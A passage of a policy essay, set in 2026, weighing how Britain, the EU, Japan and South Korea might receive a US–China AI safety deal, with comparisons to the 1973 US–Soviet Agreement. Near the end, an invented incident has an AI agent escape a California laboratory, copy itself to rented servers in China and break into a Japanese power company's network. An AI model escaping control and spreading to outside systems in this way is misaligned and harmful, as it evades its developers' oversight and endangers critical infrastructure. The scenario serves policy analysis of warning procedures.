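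Trump's opposition to global rules makes this worse. At the APEC meeting on 19 November, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi had called in July for shared international rules and technical standards. If Washington refuses to negotiate rules in a larger group but keeps talking to Beijing, any rules it accepts are likely to be bilateral. An American official could answer that Trump does not want binding rules with China either, which seems to be true at present. Excluded states would then have little to object to, even though they had no say.

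Critics of condominium would have a stronger case against the other Shenzhen meeting. On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in which they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, called for reform of the United Nations and defended the immunity of state officials from international courts. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes Xi as saying, "When major powers live in harmony, the world is at peace". But Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, said, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer."

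The declaration was weak in substance. It set no date for the nuclear dialogue, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, argued that the three leaders agreed on too little for it even to be a division of the world into spheres of influence. I don't see an AI condominium in it, but other governments will interpret the next AI announcement in light of meetings like this one.

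### The case for a larger bilateral deal

Kissinger made one of the best-known arguments for starting with two countries in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an article he wrote with the political scientist Graham Allison for *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023. They argued that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutions and computing power to train the most advanced models, which gave the two a brief opportunity to agree on limits before the technology spread. They wanted Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers in person and then appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to advise them. An international body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would come later.

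If two countries develop most frontier AI, an agreement between them covers most of the danger, and including twenty more governments would bring more objections without much more safety. Each of the two governments also has a reason to wait for the other to act, because a company that slows down to test a model may lose ground to a rival in the other country. Amodei has argued along these lines that tighter regulation of frontier AI would need co-operation between Washington and Beijing, though he also wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

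Small talks may move faster than large ones, but they can still be slow compared with AI development. The 1973 Agreement involved about as few people as a major agreement can, yet it took thirteen months from the first firm Soviet text to the signing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which involved many more governments, took nearly three years from the first American draft. AI companies can release several generations of models in thirteen months. A notification procedure might be agreed faster, because it requires neither side to give up anything.

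Kissinger and Allison also conceded that nuclear arms control is an imperfect guide for AI, because private companies lead in AI, models are much harder to count than missiles, and the technology changes too quickly for negotiations that last years.

### The case against signing one

The first objection to a larger deal is that these difficulties would make compliance hard to check. The United States could photograph Soviet missile silos from space, but a satellite image of a Chinese data centre does not show whether the computers inside are training a model. Inspectors or monitoring devices might help, but each side would have to give the other access to some of its most valuable facilities. Without such checks, a limit on development would mostly hold back the more honest party. This objection is much weaker for an exchange of warnings, because a false report gains the sender little.

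Export controls on chips are a second problem. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to American export controls as one of the questions the two governments have to settle. Beijing has an obvious interest in arguing that partners in safety should not restrict each other's access to chips. If Washington accepted that argument, it would be increasing China's AI capability in exchange for Chinese caution, and the extra chips could make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. American negotiators could refuse to link the two issues, but this is difficult when the same officials are also negotiating trade.

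The record on durability is also poor. The Geneva channel lasted less than a year, and Trump's remarks in October came within days of his own government's announcement. Reorganizing AI policy around an American promise would be a considerable risk for China as much as for American allies.

Excluded states would raise the last objection, that once two powers have agreed on definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model or a serious incident, other governments find it hard to reopen them. The West Germans had this trouble with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the September talks to begin with basic terms of this kind, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

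On balance, the case for two-party talks is strong when the subject is warnings or restraints on the two countries' own forces, but much weaker when it is limits on training or computing power. Such limits would depend on checks that neither government has yet accepted, and on equipment makers in other countries.

### Where the comparison with 1973 breaks down

No ally depends on an American promise to use AI in its defence in the way that West Germany depended on the promise to use nuclear weapons. An American president will not have to decide whether to risk New York by using an AI model to defend Seoul. The most serious complaint of 1973, about the American nuclear guarantee, is therefore considerably weaker when applied to an AI deal.

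The Shenzhen understanding is a partial exception. American commanders hope to use many drones to offset China's advantage in numbers near its coast, and NATO relied on nuclear weapons for a similar reason. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". A strict rule that a human must approve every military decision involving AI could slow such a defence, especially if China jammed the links between the drones and their operators. But the looser rule in Bessent's interview would probably change little, because Pentagon policy already requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. An ally would therefore want to know which of his two versions the leaders had agreed to.

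Allies may also fear that Washington will bargain away their commercial interests. The Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023 after American pressure. If Washington relaxed its chip controls as part of a deal with Beijing, Dutch and Japanese companies would have lost sales for a policy the United States had abandoned.

Private companies make joint rule harder. The American and Soviet governments owned every weapon Nixon and Brezhnev were discussing, but the US government does not own OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Beijing has more control over Chinese companies, but it does not write their code. The companies also have offices, customers and legal duties in allied countries, so allied governments can demand information or impose conditions without asking Washington. Foreign ministries in 1973 had no similar way to get information from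 Soviet missile units.

An allied government might notice that the heads of six American companies signed an accord with Trump's backing, while it had no part in his talks with Xi. The companies have a good claim to be included because they know what their models can do. But they are new participants who come ahead of the allies, which strengthens the allies' complaint about having no voice.

Allies that supply essential products for chipmaking and AI computing are in a better position to influence a US–China deal than any NATO member was in 1973. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies supply most of the high-speed memory that AI processors use, and Japan provides important materials and equipment. A deal to limit computing power would be hard to enforce without these countries, so they could ask to help write it,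 much as the non-nuclear states could with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This weakens the complaint that other governments have no say, but only for some governments and some deals. The United States and China can run the incident channel without Dutch chipmaking machines. A country with neither chipmakers nor a large market has no more leverage over them than Denmark had over Nixon in 1973.

The third complaint of 1973 was that the agreement left other states exposed to attack. Whether it applies to AI now depends mainly on how the two powers word any future promise. A pledge by Washington and Beijing not to use AI for cyberattacks on each other's power grids would have the same defect as the first Soviet draft. It would make both countries safer but leave the Philippines and Japan no safer, or slightly less safe if Chinese hackers had more time to target them. The two governments have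 published no such pledge.

Taiwan is the most exposed, as China was in 1973. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. According to Xinhua, in one conversation in Shenzhen Xi both proposed closer work on AI safety and told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. There is no evidence that the two leaders traded concessions on one subject for concessions on the other. An American president who valued Chinese co-operation on AI might become more reluctant to anger Beijing over Taiwan, but American companies' dependence on Taiwanese chips gives him a strong reason not to let China take the island.

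## How Britain and the European Union might receive a US–China AI deal

European governments had no part in the US–China talks of 2026. Their best-documented statements on AI from that year are mostly about dangerous models, access to American technology, and investment, and none is a verdict on the incident channel or the Shenzhen understanding. This doesn't show that London, Paris and Berlin were content, or even that they said nothing, because a minister's answer in parliament or an ambassador's complaint can easily pass unnoticed. Protests can also come late, as in 1973, when Jobert made his fullest one almost five months after the agreement was signed.

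### What European leaders have said

The closest thing to an official European position is a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission (the EU's executive), gave to the European Parliament on 16 September, a week before Xi reached Washington. She said that the heads of the most advanced AI companies wanted to slow down work on self-improving models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, also quote her as wanting to "team up" with Canada, Britain and others on testing, verification and early warning. The Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of initiatives issued with the speech, includes a plan to bring the main frontier laboratories together and discuss how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier".

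Von der Leyen was therefore planning to work through companies and friendly governments, which she could do without an invitation from Washington or Beijing. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and that Europe had no credible answer to what it would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Until it has that answer, the Commission will struggle to tell the two powers what it wants from them.

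Talk of a "G2", in which the United States and China settle the world's business between them, is easier to find among commentators than officials. As Xi's visit ended, García Herrero (2026) wrote in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that Europe had no place in the AI talks. She foresaw "a G2 managing its own incidents bilaterally", an American club for allies, a Chinese club for the Global South, and Brussels regulating products it does not make. According to her, eight EU member states had backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models, but it was ignored at the summit. She is right that Europe was absent, but this G2 was not deciding very much, since by her own account neither Trump nor Xi would agree to slow down.

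In November the Europeans were arguing with Washington over a separate text, a US proposal to turn Pax Silica, the American supply-chain pact, into a wider agreement on economic security. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), EU countries objected to vague definitions, the risk to their freedom to regulate, and the term "superintelligence". The White House had said in September that Xi agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. EU law attaches duties to defined terms such as "general-purpose AI model", so Europeans would have trouble applying a US–China text that used different terms.

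President Emmanuel Macron of France called on 3 December for more public and private investment in AI so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). Macron was worried that two competitors were pulling ahead, whereas Jobert had charged that two powers were deciding for everyone else. Germany's attitude is harder to judge, but it evidently wanted to stay close to the American supply chain, since it joined Pax Silica in June along with the EU.

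Britain seemed ready to go further than the others. In October its government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to press reports summarized in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to lead the world in regulating AI, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026). But Trump opposes global rules, and Britain needs his co-operation to keep testing American models.

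### The AI Security Institute and its access to models

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI. It tests models before companies release them. Because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, its findings can reach ministers quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

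The AI Security Institute's staff know something about both sides' models, which could make them useful to an American negotiator. In one set of hacking tests, the institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone proposing a limit on capability would want to know the current gap, because it suggests how soon the limit would start to restrain China as well as the United States.

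The institute agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly with its American counterpart, and the two examined an Anthropic model together later that year. It also has a newer research agreement with Google DeepMind, which is based in London. But as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on companies' goodwill.

In September 2026 the White House showed how easily it could interrupt this access. It wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Kommersant, citing Politico, reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold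 new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the company may have had its own reasons.

News of the request came out during Xi's visit. Trump was agreeing to a channel for warning China about AI incidents while his officials were asking companies to keep unreleased models from a close ally. British officials almost certainly noticed the contrast, although no evidence connects the two decisions and a warning about an accident reveals much less than a model does.

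Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they promise to share information on frontier risks and say they will explore staff exchanges and co-ordinated tests. This was a sensible precaution, but Canada cannot replace the American companies whose models the institute most needs to see.

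### Whether Britain could repeat its role of 1972

Kissinger wanted British help with drafting partly because he had shut out the State Department. Bessent needs such help less because he can turn to the Commerce Department's testing centre and to AI companies. A hotline requires little more than contacts, a definition of an incident and a rule about when to call, so if he were negotiating one, the British government would probably hear about it only shortly before everyone else.

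Britain would have more to offer if the deal limited AI capabilities. The United States and China would need tests that both trusted, and few governments have as much experience designing them as Britain's. China might accept a British test slightly more readily than an American one, though it would know how closely Britain and the United States work together.

If the White House did ask for help and insisted on secrecy, British officials might make a harmful clause vaguer before anyone signed the deal, as Brimelow did with the 1973 Agreement. But von der Leyen has named Britain as a partner in verification and early warning. If the British had known for six months that Washington and Beijing were fixing a limit on the models Europeans could buy, and said nothing, their European partners would have good reason to stop confiding in them. Heath had the same trouble with Jobert after hiding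 an American draft from him.

Burnham would risk less than Heath did, because Britain has left the EU. He would still risk something, because the EU regulates the same models and Britain, which has no vote on those rules, has to rely on goodwill in Brussels too. Britain could limit the damage by asking at the outset for permission to tell a few named partners.

The institute's dependence on Washington may also affect what Britain says in public. Washington interrupted access to new models in September and restored it in October, and British ministers know it could interrupt access again if Britain campaigned too hard for rules that Trump opposes.

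### The AI Act, American models and Dutch machines

The EU has more legal power over frontier AI than Britain. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. It can demand information from a company, evaluate its models and order the company to restrict or withdraw them in the EU. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

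The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would not affect the Act, which excludes systems used only for military purposes. The incident channel overlaps slightly with the Act. Under the code of practice that most large American developers have signed, a company has up to five days to send the Commission a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Washington could warn Beijing within the hour, so the Commission might learn of a breach days after Chinese officials did.

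A limit on capability would cause a more serious conflict. If Washington and Beijing agreed that any model below a certain score was safe to release, American companies would ask why the Commission still needed to examine those models. The Commission could insist on doing so anyway. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in July that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). He was talking about a planned EU–US dialogue on technology, but would presumably say the same about rules that Washington had settled with China.

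Europe's dependence on the companies it regulates makes that position harder to hold. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70 per cent of the European cloud market and European providers have 15 per cent, according to a 2025 Synergy Research Group report quoted by the trade association WITA. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models, in Europe and elsewhere, on the orders of the US Commerce Department. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, but Axios noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to restore them.

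*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin research institute GPPi, predicts that any American administration will use access to advanced AI as both reward and threat for as long as American companies are ahead. A deal with China could make the threat easier to justify. If the two powers had promised each other to stop dangerous models from spreading, Washington could present another order like June's as keeping that promise.

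The Netherlands has the most leverage in Europe because ASML's machines are essential for making advanced chips. The Dutch government, not the Commission, issues the export licences, so American negotiators would probably call The Hague first if a deal changed what China could buy. The Netherlands stayed out of Pax Silica when it began, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, published before the EU signed. But Washington can use its own export laws to constrain the Dutch, because the machines contain American parts. Private talks between Washington and The Hague would not help Belgium or Denmark.

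### Whether a deal would speed up technological sovereignty

Virkkunen said the June cut-off showed the need for "technological sovereignty", roughly the ability to run essential technology without another country's permission. The Commission has a package of measures on chips, cloud services and AI, and is pursuing a law intended to triple the EU's computing capacity. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that the EU now took the subject more seriously than ever but had not effectively reduced its dependence.

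A US–China hotline would hardly change this. An agreement between two other governments to exchange warnings gives no one a reason to build a data centre, and the June order was already a stronger reason to seek independence than a hotline could be.

A joint ceiling on model capability might have more effect, but it isn't clear in which direction. French ministers could say that two foreign governments were now deciding how good a European model could be, and ask for money to support Mistral, France's leading AI developer. But a ceiling would also stop the frontier from advancing, which would make catching up cheaper and less urgent. Von der Leyen said in September that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. If the Commission believes this, it might be happy to keep buying American models.

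European governments would still face the choice GPPi describes. They can support their own suppliers, which may cost more and for now means weaker models, or buy the best American or Chinese technology and become more vulnerable to pressure. Independence from American software would still leave them dependent on China. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, Commission President von der Leyen (2026) put Europe's dependence on China at more than 80 per cent for many critical raw materials, including some needed for chips. A ceiling would probably strengthen the case for sovereignty, but it is less likely to bring its supporters a much larger budget.

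### Reasons to expect a welcome

Europeans may mind less than all this suggests. For years they have been asking both powers to manage AI risk. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature". The Netherlands and South Korea have led conferences on military AI that produced declarations in favour of human control. China did not endorse the 2024 Seoul declaration, so if Beijing confirmed the Shenzhen understanding, Dutch diplomats could reasonably claim some credit.

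Thomas Greminger, a Swiss diplomat who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argued for such a deal in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He wrote that rivals can co-operate when they see the same threat, and that "the bar for cooperation need not be high". He hoped a deal would lead to a global compact with shared definitions of extreme risk and minimum safeguards, so he was not asking other states to leave the matter to Washington and Beijing.

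Britain and the European Union would probably welcome a narrow safety deal. An AI agent that escaped in California could reach a hospital in Lyon, and Europeans would benefit from anything that stopped Chinese officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. European leaders who had called for action since 2023 would also look foolish if they objected. A broad deal is less likely to be welcomed, since NATO governments disliked the 1973 Agreement even though they wanted détente.

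### An incident hotline and a joint ceiling compared

No larger deal exists yet, so forecasts of how the four capitals would respond to one rest on inference. Two imagined versions help separate the complaints. In the first, the hotline, Washington and Beijing staff the incident channel around the clock and promise to warn each other within an hour of losing control of a model. In the second, the ceiling, they stop their companies from releasing any model that could pass an agreed test, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, but both governments remain free to use stronger models themselves.

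Two of the complaints of 1973, the lack of a voice and exposure to attack, would apply directly to a US–China AI deal. The fear of abandonment would become a fear that Washington might cut off or bargain away Europeans' access to the AI models they rely on.

| Capital | Likely complaint about a hotline | Likely complaint about a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| London | Little, if Washington passes warnings on | No voice, unless British experts help to write the test; possible loss of access |
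| Paris | No voice, mostly as a matter of rank | No voice, strongly felt; a lasting second rank for French developers |
| Berlin | Late warning for German industry | Abandonment, if companies lose models they have built on; exposure to stronger state-run models |
| Brussels | No voice, because Beijing hears first | No voice, because the two powers would be setting a standard that EU law already covers |

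The hotline would prompt a real but mild complaint. Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a Hamburg port operator's systems at nine on a Sunday evening. Chinese officials know by ten, but the German government doesn't hear until the next morning. Berlin would be annoyed, as NATO allies were over the 1973 alert, but it would still prefer this to Beijing hearing nothing and blaming the American government for the next intrusion.

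France would probably object most loudly to a ceiling. It is still trying to catch up, so a ceiling would look much like the test ban it refused to join in 1963. A promise between Washington and Beijing would not bind Mistral, but Mistral needs American chips, and Washington could make their sale conditional on respecting the limit. Germany would have more reason to be quiet in public. Companies such as Siemens and SAP sell industrial and business software, and if they had built products on American models, the German government's first concern would be to keep those models available.

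Supporters of a ceiling might overlook the complaint that it could leave Europeans exposed to attack. If the ceiling covered only the models that companies released, German hospitals and French power companies would have to defend their networks with weaker models than American and Chinese intelligence agencies could use to attack them. Britain might get some help from stronger models through its intelligence ties with the United States, which would give EU countries another reason to resent its special position. A ceiling that also bound governments would avoid this problem but would be much harder to check.

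*The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in the United States. Britain, France, Germany and the EU all belong to the G20, so their leaders can ask there for the same warnings that Beijing gets. Washington could promise this while giving up almost nothing, and it would address most of the complaint about a hotline. If the deal set a ceiling, Europeans would need a say before the two powers fixed the test, because the test would decide which models Europeans could buy.

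## How Japan and South Korea might receive a US–China AI deal

Japan, more than any European ally, remembers learning late about American dealings with China. On 15 July 1971 Nixon announced on television that Kissinger had secretly visited Beijing and that he would go there himself. The Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, had only a few minutes' warning. Under American pressure, Japan had for two decades recognized the government on Taiwan instead of the one in Beijing, and Sato had defended that policy at home.

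A month later Nixon cut the dollar's link to gold and put a surcharge on imports, again with almost no notice. Schaller's *The Nixon 'Shocks' and U.S.–Japan Strategic Relations* quotes Nixon as wanting to "stick it to the Japanese" with these measures. In January 1972 Sato, usually reserved, bluntly told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that "uneasiness and irritation" had become pervasive among the Japanese people.

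Nixon could easily have told Sato sooner. They had agreed in November 1969 to install a hot line between their offices to make consultation easier. But Nixon and Kissinger feared leaks and shared little with the State Department, which knew Japan best. Kissinger also found Japanese officials dull and, according to Schaller, allegedly called them "little Sony salesmen".

Japan responded by making its own agreement with Beijing. Kakuei Tanaka succeeded Sato in July 1972, flew to China that September and established diplomatic relations, more than six years before the United States did.

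### Tokyo and the 1973 Agreement

Kleiman listed Japan among the places hostile to the "smell" of condominium, but he was writing from London and gave no Japanese example. The official record is more favorable. Tanaka and Nixon expressed "satisfaction" with progress in arms control and the avoidance of conflict, and named the 1973 Agreement as an example, in the *Joint Communique of Japanese Prime Minister Tanaka and U.S. President Nixon* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1973), issued on 1 August. Nixon also confirmed that the United States meant to keep "an adequate level of deterrent forces" in the region.

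Governments often express satisfaction in communiqués without feeling any, but Japan rejected some of the American wording for the two countries' 1973 statement. The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S.* (2008), a report on declassified papers, describes how Tokyo kept out a sentence about quickly ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing opposition within the ruling party. Tokyo could probably have softened the sentence on the 1973 Agreement too, so either it had no strong objection or it did not think the point worth a quarrel.

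Nixon and Tanaka also discussed the Soviet summit and "superpower security relations" in private on 31 July, according to the document list in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–12*. In the part of the conversation quoted in a US State Department editorial note, Nixon said Japan could have nuclear weapons if it chose. Tanaka replied that it would not, and that the Japanese people wished to work with the free nations "in full consultation with the United States". He had good reason to mention consultation, because Nixon had announced his trip to China in 1971 without consulting Japan.

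Geography probably explains some of the calm. Soviet forces could not invade Japan by land, so Japan's defence did not depend on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first if it were losing a land war. But Japanese officials had worried about superpower arms talks before. *米ソ核軍備管理交渉と日本*, Ishimoto's (石本凌也) study of Japan and SALT, traces their anxiety to the start of those negotiations in 1969.

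Washington could also surprise Tokyo by including it. Yamamoto (山本), in *「ヨーロッパの年」と日本外交、1973―74年*, reports that the Japanese government was astonished when Kissinger's Year of Europe speech proposed bringing Japan into a new Atlantic charter. Nobody had consulted Japan about the plan beforehand.

Nixon later made a more useful promise, that Kissinger would keep Tokyo informed about negotiations with Moscow, because they "vitally affect you and the Europeans". This was still less than the consultation Tanaka had asked for. The State Department's record of the conversation is titled *Memorandum of Conversation, Washington, May 21, 1973, noon*, but it must date from 1974, since Nixon asks about India's nuclear test.

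### South Korea as a subject of other governments' talks

The United States and China discussed South Korea's protection directly. During his secret visit in July 1971, Kissinger told Zhou Enlai that most American troops could conceivably leave Korea before the end of a second Nixon term. Nixon had just withdrawn one of the two American divisions there. President Park Chung Hee responded to these years of uncertainty by opening talks with North Korea, tightening his own rule and starting a secret nuclear weapons programme.

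On 14 June 1973, Kissinger gave Huang Zhen a memorandum on two United Nations bodies in South Korea, at the same meeting where China refused his joint declaration. In it, according to the US State Department, the United States explained that it supported dissolving the UN Commission for the Unification and Rehabilitation of Korea and had decided to postpone discussion of the UN Command. The commission had achieved little. The command mattered much more, because it was the American-led force that had signed the 1953 armistice.

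The UN General Assembly dissolved the commission that November, but the command still exists, so South Korea lost little of military value. But South Korea was not yet a UN member and could not vote on the future of either body. China, which had fought against it twenty years earlier, had a veto in the Security Council and had received a private explanation from Kissinger.

### Tokyo's view of the Trump–Xi meetings

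Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has had much better access to the White House than Sato did. She met Trump in New York on 22 September 2026, two days before his Washington talks with Xi, and he phoned her afterwards. The Straits Times' *PM Takaichi says Japan, US agree to collaborate on various issues over China* (2026) reports that she called the two countries "allies with the highest mutual trust". The New York meeting could count as consultation because it gave her a chance to influence what Trump said to Xi, while the phone call only informed her.

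She had some reason to stress the alliance. At the Washington talks, Trump recalled that the United States and China had been allies in the Second World War, and Xi said they had "stood shoulder to shoulder" against Japanese militarist aggressors. Before the visit, her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, had said only that Japan would follow it "with strong interest", according to Japan Today's *Japan to closely monitor U.S.-China summit*.

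Trump telephoned Takaichi again on the night of 19 November, after the Shenzhen meetings. She then told reporters that Japan supported the International Criminal Court and that its position differed from Washington's, according to *PM Takaichi Speaks with Trump after U.S.-China-Russia Summit* (2026). So she was willing to disagree publicly with something the three powers had said together, at least on a subject that did not affect Japan's defence.

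At a French-hosted meeting on 9 November, Takaichi said that international co-operation on AI is essential because cyberattacks and loss of control cross borders. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) also reports that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. A US–China hotline would be consistent with her view that these risks cross borders, but it would not give Japan the role she wants in managing them.

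The economist C. Fred Bergsten proposed a US–China "G-2" in the mid-2000s, and Trump revived the term in October 2025 to announce his meeting with Xi in Busan, South Korea. Commentators in Japan and South Korea who fear that the US will bypass their countries to deal with China speak of "Japan passing" and "Korea passing". The first phrase dates from 1998, when President Bill Clinton spent nine days in China without stopping in Japan. These phrases show that the worry is familiar, but they are not government positions on AI.

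### What Seoul has asked for

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has mostly presented AI as an opportunity. At the G7 summit in June 2026, he wanted all countries to share its benefits, according to *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump*. At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, he offered other members a planned Asia-Pacific AI Center as "a hub for regional AI cooperation". *Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth* (2026) also quotes his goal of an "AI basic society" in which everyone benefits.

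Lee's public agenda for that trip included supply chains and peace on the Korean Peninsula, according to *President Lee to tout AI, supply chain ties at ASEAN, APEC events*. Neither subject gives him much reason to attack a deal between Washington and Beijing. He needs both governments if talks with North Korea are to make progress.

### The nearest comparison is West Germany

Like West Germany in 1973, Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on American forces to protect it from the other party to the deal. Georg Leber, West Germany's defence minister, went to Washington to ask whether the Americans would still act in time. A Japanese defence minister would more likely ask whether the United States would hold back over Taiwan to protect an AI deal.

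There is evidence for both answers. Jerdén and colleagues report that Trump held back a roughly $14 billion arms package for Taiwan after his May meeting with Xi, and called it a negotiating chip. They found no confirmed concession to Beijing in September. But Trump urged Xi that month to repair relations with Japan and lift export restrictions on goods including rare earths, according to a South China Morning Post story cited in Japan Today's *Trump urged Xi to mend ties with Japan, lift export controls*. Tokyo would welcome the help, but it also made Japan's supplies another subject of US–China negotiation.

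Japan is worse placed than West Germany was to question both parties to a deal. Brandt could do so because he had received Brezhnev in Bonn shortly before the signing. Takaichi angered Beijing in November 2025 by saying that an attack on Taiwan could bring a Japanese military response. A year later she left the APEC gathering in Shenzhen without formal talks with Xi, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*, so she depends on Trump for an account of what he and Xi agreed.

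The comparison fits South Korea less well. The United States protects it mainly against North Korea, which would not be a party to the deal, and Lee can speak to Xi himself. Seoul might therefore welcome a US–China agreement on AI that Tokyo distrusted, especially if it made Beijing more willing to restrain Pyongyang. Seoul's fear would be closer to the one from the 1970s, that the two powers would go on to settle something about Korea without it.

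Military AI could be an exception. South Korea's army is shrinking because of the low birth rate, and the government plans to guard more of the border with unmanned systems. A US–China rule that humans must take part in every military decision would not bind South Korea. But an American general would command the combined US and South Korean forces in a war, so the rule could still affect how quickly they responded to artillery fire from North Korea, which would have made no such commitment.

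### Memory chips, materials and equipment

As suppliers to the chip industry, Japan and South Korea have leverage that West Germany lacked. Demand for chips was outpacing supply in July 2026 and driving technology companies towards South Korea's memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, according to *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit, calls for new AI era* (Cherney and Yang, 2026). Japanese companies dominate the markets for the light-sensitive coatings used to print advanced chips and the machines that apply them.

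If Washington and Beijing agreed on how much computing power each could add, they would want Seoul and Tokyo to report or restrict hardware sales. Without threatening anyone, South Korean and Japanese officials could say that new export rules would need legislation, which would be easier to pass if they had seen the draft agreement.

But Japan and South Korea would probably want different terms. Washington has restricted sales of advanced memory to China since December 2024, including some by South Korean companies, so a deal that relaxed the limits could bring Samsung and SK Hynix new orders. Both companies also run large factories in China that need American permission to import equipment. Japan would worry more about what China did with the extra chips. It also needs Chinese rare earths, which makes its own threats less credible.

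Japan and South Korea have also used this kind of leverage against each other. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and the quarrel took almost four years to settle. Washington could exploit such a division by negotiating with each separately, as Kissinger tried to do with the Europeans.

South Korea can also get information by asking the companies. In July Lee met the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Broadcom in San Francisco and asked them to take a larger part in Korean AI investment (The Korea Times, *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs, calls for greater roles in Korea's AI investment projects*, 2026). Companies that want Korean memory and data centres might agree to warn Seoul about serious incidents. Such warnings would help with an incident hotline, over which chips otherwise give the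 allies little influence.

### A hypothetical incident

In this invented case, an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and reaches a Japanese electricity company through servers in China. The incident channel is working, and Washington has no duty to inform allies. All times are Tokyo time.

| Time | Event | Who knows it began as an American accident |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 1 p.m. | The agent leaves a laboratory in California and copies itself to rented servers in China | Nobody |
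| 3 p.m. | The company discovers the escape | The company |
| 4 p.m. | The company tells Washington | The company and Washington |
| 4.30 p.m. | The agent enters the network of an electricity company in Kyushu | The company and Washington |
| 5 p.m. | Washington warns Beijing | The company, Washington and Beijing |
| 7 p.m. | The electricity company reports an intrusion from Chinese servers to Tokyo | The company, Washington and Beijing |
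| 9 p.m. | Chinese engineers see that the agent has moved on to Japan | The company, Washington and Beijing |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Washington tells Tokyo | All of them |

Even the 5 p.m. warning is not certain. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal to cover AI incidents that threaten national security. But at 5 p.m. Washington knows only that an agent is running on some rented computers, so an official might reasonably decide to wait.

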